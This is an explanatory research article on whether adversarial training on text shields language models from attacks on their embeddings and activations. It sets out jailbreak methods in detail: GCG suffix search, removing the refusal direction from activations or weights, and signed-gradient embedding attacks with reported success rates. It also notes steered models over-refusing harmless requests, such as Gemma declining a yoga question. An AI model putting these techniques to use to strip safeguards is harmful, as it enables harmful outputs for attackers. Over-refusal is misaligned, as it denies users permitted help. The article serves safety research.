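# Does adversarial training on text protect language models against attacks on their embeddings?

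## Text, embeddings and activations as places to attack a model

Large language models continue a piece of text one word or word fragment at a time. Developers of chat models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma train them to refuse harmful requests. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past the refusal. In adversarial training, a defence adopted from computer vision, developers attack their own model during training and teach it to refuse despite the attack. In the most direct version, they attack the model by adding text to a harmful request.

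Training on text seems right for a hosted chatbot, since text is what its users can send. But many capable models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters (the weights) and run them. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Soft Prompt Threats* that a person who does this has full access to the numbers inside the model and can often work on consumer hardware. An attacker can then alter those numbers directly instead of going through text. Whether training on text protects a model against this depends partly on how text becomes numbers.

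### One prompt on its way through a model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses a harmless request for three benefits of yoga to physical health as a test prompt. Chat software wraps such a request in a template, which marks the start and end of the user's turn and often includes a system prompt with standing instructions from the developer. A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary $\mathcal V$, which turns the prompt into a list of whole numbers, $t_1,\dots,t_n$. Someone who uses the model through an API, the interface through which a company offers access, controls little besides the wording of the request. They can rephrase it or add a string of nonsense to the end. Someone who has the model's weights can also rewrite or delete the system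 prompt.

The model next looks up each token in its embedding matrix $W^E$, which has one column of $d$ numbers per token. The column for token $t_i$ is that token's embedding, $E(t_i)$. Llama 2 7B, a model that many of the experiments use, has 32,000 columns of 4,096 numbers each. Text can therefore put only 32,000 different vectors at any one position, in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The rest of the network will also process any other vector of the right length, according to *Prompt Embedding Inputs* from vLLM, a program for running models. An attacker who runs the model can supply whatever vectors they like. An API user normally can't, although the operator of a vLLM server can allow this with a flag. vLLM's developers advise doing so only for trusted users, and warn that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program.

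From here on the model works only with vectors. The embedding becomes the first activation, $x_i^{(1)}=E(t_i)$, and each layer $l$ adds two terms to it:

$$\tilde x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde x_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention term (Attn) brings in information from the current and earlier positions, so the vector for "health" can encode that the topic is yoga. The MLP, a small neural network, transforms each position separately. The equations leave out some details, such as how the model represents word order. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Anyone who runs the model can stop the computation at a layer, change the activations and let it continue. Ordinary chat APIs don't allow this.

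After the last layer the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is then a product,

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_i p_\theta(y_i\mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<i}$ for the part of the answer already written. A holder of the weights can interfere at this stage as well, by writing the first few words of the answer and leaving the model to go on from there. They can also retrain the weights, which is a different kind of attack from one that changes only vectors.

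### Refusal training

Nothing in these equations separates a harmful request from a request about yoga. That difference comes from fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, which makes refusal the likely answer to harmful requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote down a compact form of the objective in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks. For a harmful prompt $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a refusal $y$, it has two losses:

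$$L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1-p_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\big).$$

Training lowers the first loss by making the refusal more likely and the second by making the harmful answer less likely. A third loss, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. Without it, the model could easily do well on the first two by refusing everything. A milder form of this failure, in which the model refuses some harmless requests, is called over-refusal.

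Refusal training on plain requests protects a model well against some attacks but not others. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama 3 8B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The success rate of direct harmful requests fell from 8.6% to zero, but the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, rose from 8.9% to 14.3%. The training data included harmful requests, but none that had been rewritten to get past the model.

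### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard way to put attacks into training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who worked on image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the task as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss $L$ for each example $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data $\mathcal D$. The perturbation set $S$ contains all the changes an attacker may make. For images, Mądry and colleagues allowed a small change to every pixel.

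If the worst-case loss is small, no change in $S$ will fool the network, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $S$. It also depends on solving the inner problem well, which in practice requires a good search. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest and moves back into $S$ whenever a step leaves it. Even so, their best networks classified only about 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small photographs correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, so the worst-case loss was still well above zero within the set they trained on.

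Language models need a modified version, which Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) set out in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. An attacker on a chat model wants a particular harmful answer $\hat y$, and any old mistake won't do. The inner search therefore looks for the change that makes $\hat y$ most likely,

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta\in T(x)} -\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta),$$

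and the outer step applies the toward and away losses to the attacked prompt. $T(x)$ is again the perturbation set. When it consists of texts, the procedure is token-level adversarial training. Some developers fix the adversarial texts in advance, in which case there is no inner search and the model trains on a sample of attacks instead of the worst ones. Others search as they train, as Mazeika and colleagues do in R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense).

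### Four perturbation sets

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, four choices of $T(x)$ matter most. A semicolon means "followed by", $\epsilon$ is a fixed radius, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ measures the length of a vector, and $f_\ell$ is the computation up to layer $\ell$.

| Place of attack | Inputs or activations that the attacker can produce | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Text suffix of $m$ tokens | $\{\,x;s \;:\; s\in\mathcal V^m\,\}$ | Text |
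| Embeddings within a radius | $\{\,E(x)+\delta \;:\; \lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i\le n\,\}$ | Weights |
| Unbounded embeddings | $\{\,E(x);e \;:\; e\in\mathbb R^{m\times d}\,\}$ | Weights |
| Activations at layer $\ell$ | $\{\,f_\ell(x)+\delta \;:\; \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon\,\}$ | Weights |

The text set is finite but enormous. With Llama 2's vocabulary there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens.

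The bounded embedding set surrounds each token of the prompt with a small ball. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius at 5% to 10% of the average magnitude of a token embedding, depending on the model. This set has no member in common with the text set, because a suffix adds new positions to the prompt, while perturbations within the balls only change the embeddings at existing positions. This makes it rather surprising that continuous adversarial training, which draws its attacks from such balls, helps against text attacks at all. Fu and Wang (2026) describe the reason as unknown and offer a first theoretical account in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*.

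Schwinn and colleagues used the unbounded set. They put no limit on the size of the vectors because they wanted the worst case, and they appended new vectors to leave those of the request intact. The set contains every text suffix $s$ of the same length, since $e$ can equal $E(s)$, but almost everything else in it corresponds to no text. An attacker cannot in general recover a text attack by rounding each vector to the nearest token. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) studied attacks that use a single optimised vector and found that the distance to the nearest token was often larger than the error the attack could tolerate.

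The set of activations an attack can use depends on the layer, and some of these activations are even further from text. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note that some activations do not arise from any real input. They allowed changes within a single radius at one layer. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once, each with its own limit, and changed activations only at prompt positions.

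### Why the text set is slow to search

A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in each number of an input. Embeddings and activations can change slightly, so an attacker can follow the gradient and move every vector at once. In text, an attacker can only replace a token with a different one, so Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, uses the gradient only to choose which tokens to try.

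GCG appends a suffix to a harmful request and tries to maximise the probability that the answer opens by agreeing. It represents each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The token's embedding is $W^E$ times this vector, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is an estimate of how swapping in that token would change the loss. The estimate is rough because it assumes a small change to the vector, and a swap is a large one. GCG therefore keeps the most promising swaps at each position, draws a random batch from them, runs the model on every candidate in the batch and makes the swap with the lowest loss. It then repeats the process with the new suffix.

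Checking candidates is the slow part. Zou and colleagues tested 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 runs of the model for one attack. When they optimised a suffix for each request, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 56% on Llama 2 7B. PEZ, an older method that relies on moving to the nearest token, succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna and 0% on Llama 2.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes per test case for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, generating one suffix for each of 1,000 training prompts takes about two weeks on a single processor, and the suffixes become less effective as training changes the weights. *SecPO* (October 2026), a paper on training against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, still describes GCG-style search as computationally demanding inside the training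 loop. Even so, its experiments mostly use text attacks, partly because the attackers it considers can supply only text.

### The refusal direction

Not every attack on activations needs a search for each request. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations of each group, at every layer and at each template position after the instruction. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a candidate vector for each layer and position. They kept the candidate $r$ that worked best on separate instructions: refusal had to disappear when they removed it and appear when they added it, with little other change in the model's behaviour. This is the refusal direction. With $\hat r$ for $r$ scaled to length one, the two operations are

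$$x' = x-\hat r\hat r^{\top}x \quad\text{(removal)}, \qquad x' = x+r \quad\text{(addition)}.$$

Removal deletes the part of an activation that lies along $\hat r$, at every layer and position. In 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, this led the models to answer harmful requests that they had refused before. Adding $r$ at one layer made them refuse harmless requests that they had answered before. For example, Gemma 7B refused the request about yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

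An attacker can make the removal permanent by editing the weights, with the same effect. On HarmBench requests, this edit succeeded 22.6% of the time on Llama 2 7B with the default system prompt and 79.9% of the time without it. The second figure is probably more relevant for an open-weight model, since anyone who can edit the weights can also drop the system prompt.

Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully describe how refusal comes about. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites one result that families of directions can control refusal, and another that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as those on safety grounds and those for lack of ability. Steering a model along any of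 them nevertheless produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so an attacker can still control refusal with a single direction.

### Attack success rate

Most of the experiments report an attack success rate (ASR). For a harmful behaviour $b$ and $N$ attacked prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(F(x_i),\,b\big),$$

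where $F(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Early papers searched the answer for stock phrases of refusal, which counts nonsense as a success. The HarmBench judge for most behaviours is itself a language model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B. It agreed with human labels on about 93% of a validation set, against 70% for a phrase search. An answer succeeds if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, so code with errors in it still counts. ASR therefore measures willingness more than danger.

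Agreement can be much lower on the outputs of attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), common judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than chance on average at matching human labels for 6,642 outputs from four open models. The sample was hard because it included only outputs that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result means that many published rates are too high, though not worthless, and that a modest difference between two attacks may come from the judge. The audit covered direct requests and text attacks but not embedding attacks, so it doesn't show how much judges err on those.

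Suppose a developer trains a model against token-level attacks until text suffixes almost never succeed, according to a judge we have reason to trust. Any guarantee from the min-max problem applies to the text set. What does it imply for the same model when the attacker chooses from the embedding or activation sets instead?

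## Why a gap was expected before anyone measured it

Researchers studying image classifiers faced much the same problem years before anyone attacked a chatbot's embeddings. Adversarial training gives a network no guarantee against perturbations outside the set used in training, but protection might still carry over in practice, and by 2019 these researchers had begun to test whether it did.

### Transfer between attacks on images

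Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran 32 attacks of five types on networks that sort photographs into 100 classes. Three types limit how much the pixel values may change: $L_\infty$ caps the largest single change, $L_1$ caps the total size of the changes, and $L_2$ caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values. The fourth caps the change in the numbers that JPEG compression uses to represent a picture. The fifth, elastic deformation, bends the picture by moving pixels short distances. Kang and colleagues trained separate networks against each type at several strengths, then ran every attack on every network.

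Protection carried over unevenly between types of attack. Compared with networks trained on $L_\infty$ attacks, networks trained on $L_2$ attacks did slightly worse against $L_\infty$ attacks but better against all the other types. Training on strong elastic deformation raised accuracy against that attack and lowered it against everything else. Kang and colleagues also warn that comparing a strong attack of one type with a weak attack of another can easily mislead. Casper and colleagues later saw a similar loss when they trained an image classifier against attacks with a length limit. Most of the versions they saved during training did worse against 18 unfamiliar attacks than the original classifier.

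Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain how protection against one attack can even work against protection from another. In their simplest case, a classifier has to guess a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, from $d+1$ numbers. The first number, $x_0$, usually equals the label. Each of the others is almost pure noise, but has an average of $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. Two sensible classifiers are

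$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x_0), \qquad h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i\Big).$$

An attacker who may change every number slightly can't flip $x_0$, so $f$ is safe, but can defeat $h$ by shifting each of the other numbers by $2\eta$. An attacker who may change one number a lot can flip $x_0$ and defeat $f$, but barely affects the sum in $h$. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier for this task gets at least half its answers wrong on average across the two attacks, which is no better than always guessing the same label.

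The two defences conflicted less on real photographs. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on $L_\infty$ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks. When the attacker could choose the more effective of an $L_\infty$ and an $L_1$ attack for each picture, accuracy fell to 16.4%. When the choice was between an $L_\infty$ attack and rotating and shifting the picture, it fell to 8.7%. Training on both attacks in each pair raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from leaving an attack out of training, and only a little from a conflict between the two defences.

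### Perturbed embeddings before chatbots

Language researchers were perturbing embeddings by 2016, but for a different purpose. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, wanted to use adversarial training on programs that classify texts, such as film reviews. Words don't allow small changes, so they changed the embeddings. For a text with embeddings $s$ and correct label $y$, the perturbation is

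$$r=-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g=\nabla_s \log p(y\mid s),$$

which is one step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. They then trained the classifier to give the correct label anyway.

Miyato and colleagues trained on perturbed embeddings to stop the classifier from overfitting, or learning quirks of its training examples. A variant that also learns from unlabelled reviews cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. They said explicitly that the method was not a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and they presumed that an attacker would have no access to the embedding layer. That assumption was reasonable for a classifier on a company's server, but it doesn't hold for a model whose weights anyone can download.

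Work on BERT, a model Google released in 2018, and its successors had the same purpose. These models are encoders, which turn a whole passage into vectors for tasks such as classification instead of writing text. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) deliberately set security aside and tested whether perturbed embeddings improve accuracy on ordinary text. They found a slight improvement. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, the average score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for a small BERT and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the larger RoBERTa.

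Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used perturbations to make the model's output change smoothly around each training example. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\tilde x_i-x_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, $x_i$ is the embeddings of an example, and $\ell_s$ measures how far the model's output moves when the embeddings do. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Jiang and colleagues allowed each coordinate to change by only 0.00001. Accuracy rose from 84.1% to 87.7% on a paraphrase task with about 3,700 training examples, but only from 92.9% to 93.0% on a film-review task with 67,000. This pattern makes sense, because a method that reduces overfitting should help most when training examples are scarce.

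These results are a poor guide to attacks on a chatbot's embeddings, partly because the experiments measured something else. The type of model also matters. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, a later paper, distinguishes perturbed inputs that stay within the region occupied by real data from those that leave it. Training on the first kind improves accuracy on ordinary inputs, while training on the second improves robustness. Perturbations near the input tend to stay inside the region in encoders such as BERT and to leave it in decoders, the type of model behind most chatbots.

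### The subset argument

Zhu and colleagues did make one remark about attackers. They called an adversary who works on embeddings "strictly stronger" than one who works on text, because the first can make changes that no rewording produces. In the terms of the min-max problem, suppose that a perturbation set $U$ contains everything in a smaller set $T$. Then

$$\max_{\delta\in T} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in U} L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

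If the worst case in $U$ is harmless, so is the worst case in $T$. The reverse doesn't follow, because the worst member of $U$ may lie outside $T$. Text suffixes are only part of the unbounded embedding set, so a model that withstands every suffix of 20 tokens may still fail on other choices of 20 appended vectors.

The inequality covers fewer cases than the remark by Zhu and colleagues suggests. They kept their perturbations small, and a small ball around one token may contain no other token. If it contains none, the adversary can't even swap a word for a synonym, and neither set of attacks contains the other. The same goes for bounded changes to activations. For these bounded attacks, the image experiments are a better guide than the subset argument, and in those experiments protection sometimes carried over and sometimes didn't.

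An attacker who can choose embeddings without bounds has far more options than one limited to text. Llama 2 7B has about $10^{90}$ possible text suffixes of 20 tokens. Twenty freely chosen vectors have 81,920 coordinates, each of which can take any real value, and choosing only the sign of each coordinate would already give about $10^{24{,}660}$ combinations. Text suffixes are isolated points in this space, and adversarial training on text covers only a tiny sample of them.

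Activations produced by text are just as sparse among all possible activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied steering, in which someone adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They proved that, with probability one, no prompt produces the steered activation. The proof takes one prompt at a time and treats the squared distance between its activation and the steered one as a function of the model's weights. For transformers with suitably smooth components, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of hitting. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero, and rely on an earlier result that training keeps the probability of a match at zero. Because prompts are countable,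 the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

The theorem covers vectors made by subtracting one average activation from another, such as the refusal direction. An attacker could instead build a vector that exactly matches a prompt's activation at one position, but it would almost surely not match at the next. The theorem assumes exact real numbers, so it doesn't cover quantised models, which store numbers at lower precision to save memory. However, the experiments gave the same result on a model with 4-bit weights.

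Counting and exact matches can't establish a gap on their own, though. Every training set is finite, yet image classifiers recognise new photographs because they resemble the ones in the training set. Similarly, an activation that no prompt produces could lie so close to one that a prompt does produce that the model treats the two alike. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close such activations are to future work. We also need to know how far an attacker has to move from text before the model's behaviour changes.

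An attack on embeddings can move an input into the space between and around the embeddings of real tokens. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some pairs of tokens lie very close together, such as the same word with and without a space before it, and that swapping one for the other hardly affects the output. Only a small share of swaps are so harmless. A model has to respond differently to different words, so its output must change somewhere in that space.

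### How small changes add up

A short move can be enough because an attacker can make it in thousands of coordinates at once. The classic account is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Take a refusal score that is linear in the input, $s(e)=b+w^\top e$, where $e$ has $n$ coordinates and the model refuses when the score is positive. An attacker who may change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$ does best to change every one by exactly $\epsilon$, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by

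$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert w_i\rvert=\epsilon\,m\,n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change to any one coordinate stays the same however large $n$ is, while the effect on the score grows in proportion to $n$. With $m=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the score falls by 0.04 for one embedding of 4,096 coordinates and by 0.82 for twenty of them.

Random changes move the score much less because they mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, randomly raising or lowering each of the 81,920 coordinates by 0.001 typically moves the score by about 0.003, nearly 300 times less than the attacker's changes do. Miyato and colleagues made the same point about training, and in their experiments every version with adversarial perturbations beat every version with random ones. A model that withstands random noise in its embeddings may therefore still be easy to attack.

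*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* found the same contrast for changes to a model's weights. In more than 90% of random directions, a change of a certain size left the safety score of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, unchanged on a set of harmful requests. A small change in the worst direction ruined performance across the models and abilities studied. At the embedding layer, changing the weights is much the same as changing the embeddings, since altering a token's column in the embedding matrix alters the vector that enters the model.

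*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples arise from a class boundary lying close to the data rather than from high dimension, and illustrates this with two-dimensional pictures. For a linear score, the shortest move that ends refusal has length $s(e)/\lVert w\rVert_2$, and the number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula. If the weights in the example above shrank enough to keep $\lVert w\rVert_2$ constant as their number grew, the attack would get no easier.

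Training usually does little to keep a model's decision boundary away from regions that contain no data. *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes data that fill only a few of the available dimensions. A step away from such data tends to combine several directions in which a linear classifier has large weights, so the classifier's output changes a lot. Token embeddings don't fit this description perfectly, because together they span the whole embedding space, so training on text has at least some influence on the model's behavior in every direction. But because a network is not linear, it can behave well at every token embedding while its output still changes sharply nearby.

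### A model with four tokens

An example small enough to check by hand has two-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of four tokens. The attacker appends one token to a harmful request, and the model refuses when

$$s(e)=2-3e_1+e_2$$

is positive. The last two columns of the table give the distance from each token to the line $s(e)=0$, where refusal ends, and to the nearest other token.

| Token | Embedding | Score | Distance to end of refusal | Distance to nearest token |
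|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| B | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| C | (−0.4, 0.6) | 3.8 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| D | (0.3, −0.5) | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Every score is positive, so the model refuses whichever token the attacker picks. There are only four tokens, so the developer can solve the inner problem exactly by trying them all. The worst case, D, still produces a refusal, so the developer has nothing left to fix against text attacks.

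An attacker who can edit the embedding starts from D and moves in the direction $(3,-1)$, which lowers the score fastest. The line is $0.6/\sqrt{10}\approx0.19$ away, about a third of the distance to A, the nearest other token. A move of 0.2 reaches roughly $(0.49,-0.56)$, where the score is −0.03 and the model complies. D is still the nearest token to this point, so if the attacker has to round the vector to a real token, they get D back and the model refuses again.

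*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposed a hypothesis of this kind for real models. Researchers had been optimising vectors to serve as instructions for a task, and when they rounded the results to the nearest tokens, they got words that seemed unrelated to the task. The paper's proposed explanation was that the embeddings of any text have vectors close to them that make the model carry out some task the text doesn't describe. The hypothesis concerned useful tasks, not harmful requests, but it implies that we can learn very little about what a model will do from the meaning of the nearest text.

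Mishra and colleagues later ran a comparable test on refusal in small chat models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They subtracted a refusal vector from the activations at every position of harmful prompts, which made the models answer. They then searched for a prompt that would produce the same activations, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. This search recovers a prompt exactly from its ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. When they accepted the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the models responded to it as they normally would.

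That search considered only prompts of the original length. In a further test on one of the models, Llama 3.2 1B, Mishra and colleagues used a known text attack, putting up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests in front of the prompt. With 32 or more examples, the attack started to get past refusal, but it moved the activations further from the steered ones. So a text attack and an activation attack can both defeat refusal while putting the model in quite different internal states. Training against the text attack could therefore block that attack without blocking the activation attack.

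### The case for a general rule

A developer doesn't want the model to memorise which texts to refuse, and it may not do so. It could learn to recognise harmful requests by a rule that also works between and beyond the tokens. In the four-token model, for example, training might have produced the score

$$t(e)=2-e_1.$$

The tokens then score 2, 1.5, 2.4 and 1.7, so the model still refuses all four. But now the attacker has to move a token by at least 1.5 to end refusal, which is further than the distance between any two tokens in the vocabulary. A text evaluation that records only whether the model refuses would give both versions the same perfect result, although the first is far easier to attack through its embeddings.

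The way chat models process a prompt gives some further reason for hope. Attention never draws on later positions, so vectors that an attacker appends to a request can't change what the model computes at the request's own positions. If the model recognises there that the request is harmful, that information remains available whatever comes next, and training only has to make later positions act on it. This doesn't help against an attacker who changes the request's embeddings, or who changes the activations directly.

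Models also seem to handle some inputs that no text can produce. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) changed how much each word counts in the attention calculation. They asked Llama 3 8B how many fruits are mentioned in a sentence made up of the word "apple" four times, and it correctly answered 4. As they reduced the weight of the apples, the most likely answer shifted smoothly through 3 and 2 to 1, as if the sentence contained fewer apples. Across 200 counting tasks, they got nearly three times as many different answers as they would have if the answer depended only on the number of tokens. They also report that models treat embeddings partway between two tokens as having a coherent meaning, even though such vectors almost never occur in training.

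This is good evidence that models don't simply break down away from text. It's weaker evidence about safety, because Marro and colleagues chose inputs that vary in an orderly way, while an attacker looks for the worst input available. The score $s(e)$ shows that a model can behave smoothly between tokens and still have a serious weakness close by. The score is linear, so any point on a line between two tokens scores somewhere between those tokens, and the model refuses at every such point. The successful attack on D used a point just outside the region that the four tokens enclose.

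Protection can also carry over between sets that don't overlap. In experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, protection against small embedding perturbations carried over to text suffixes. This doesn't show that protection carries over from text to embeddings, because an attacker with unbounded vectors has far more freedom than one limited to text. Even the safer rule $t(e)$ fails once $e_1$ exceeds 2. In the four-token model, the only linear score that withstands an unbounded attack is one that ignores the appended vector.

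The size of the gap therefore depends on what a network learns from adversarial text, which can only be found by experiment. Embedding attacks should succeed about as often after the training as before it if the network learns little beyond how to respond to text, but less often, as text attacks do, if it learns a general rule. A fair test needs the same model with and without adversarial training, and an embedding attack strong enough to succeed on the model without it, because a weak attack would make almost any defence look general.

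## The first embedding attacks on safety-trained models

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* by Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) describes a strong embedding attack of this kind. The attack searched for vectors that would make Llama 2 7B begin its answer to a harmful request by agreeing to help. It worked for every request in a set that Zou and colleagues had compiled to test GCG. On average it took 8.8 forward and backward passes, where a forward pass runs the model and a backward pass computes the gradient. GCG runs the model up to 256,000 times to find one suffix.

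The 100% in this experiment is a trigger rate, the share of requests for which the model agreed to help. Schwinn and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that a model that starts to comply usually continues, but some answers got stuck repeating a single phrase. Their longer 2024 study, *Soft Prompt Threats*, evaluated the answers themselves and compared the attack with text attacks and fine-tuning.

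### The objective and the update

For each request $x$ the attacker writes a target $y$, which is a short opening that agrees to help and restates the request. The attacker then places new vectors $e$ after the embeddings of the request and tries to minimise

$$L(e)=-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x);e\big).$$

GCG has the same objective, but with tokens in place of vectors. The weights stay fixed throughout, and each step changes all the vectors at once:

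$$e^{t+1}=e^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_e L(e^{t})\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so each step moves nearly every coordinate by the same amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step is the worst-case change to a linear score described in the previous section, computed with a new gradient. In the 2023 experiments, the attack also worked without the sign function but took about ten times as many steps. In the later study, Schwinn and colleagues tried several kinds of gradient descent and found signed gradient descent the most stable.

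After $t$ steps, each coordinate has moved by at most $t\alpha$. An attack that succeeds within nine steps may therefore end fairly close to where it started, even though the total size of the perturbation has no limit.

An individual perturbation minimises the loss for one request. A universal perturbation has to work for $N$ requests at once, so it minimises their average loss:

$$\min_{e}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_\theta\big(y_i\mid E(x_i);e\big).$$

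The attacker can then append the same vectors to requests that played no part in the search.

### Twenty chances to succeed

Schwinn and colleagues stopped at 20 evenly spaced points in each search, had the model answer, and gave the answer to the HarmBench judge. They counted a request as a success if the judge accepted any of the 20 answers. In the notation used earlier for ASR, with $e_i^{(k)}$ for the vectors at the $k$th stop, the measure is

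$$\mathrm{ASR}_{20}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le k\le 20} c\big(F(x_i;e_i^{(k)}),\,b_i\big).$$

This suits the threat, because someone attacking a model on their own computer can try as often as they like and keep the best answer. But it gives much higher success rates than a single try. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 98.8% of the time. The judge's mistakes also add up. If it had an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each harmless answer, it would accept at least one of 20 in 64% of cases. Successive answers from one search are not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller.

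In an earlier version of the paper, counting repeated evaluations raised the success rate from 68.5% to 100%, which gives some idea of the difference. For that version, Schwinn and colleagues used other requests and searched the answers for stock refusal phrases instead of using a model as judge. In the same experiments, a single appended vector was enough for 99.4% of requests on Vicuna and all requests on the other models.

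### Comparison with text attacks

The published version has results for three ordinary chat models. AutoDAN is a text attack that evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. The adaptive attack is also a text attack, and it starts from a template that someone has to write by hand for each model.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Average time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
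| GCG | 65.5% | 61.0% | 7.5% | 1,332–1,342 s |
| AutoDAN | 89.5% | 93.0% | 0.5% | 213–231 s |
| PAIR | 89.5% | 87.5% | 34.5% | 250–254 s |
| Adaptive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,996–2,216 s |
| Embedding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.1–1.2 s |

Llama 2 resisted the three automatic text attacks far better than the other two models, but the embedding attack worked just as well on it as on the others. The attack also succeeded on every request to Llama 3 70B, which is ten times the size, and on two models with a defence called circuit breaking.

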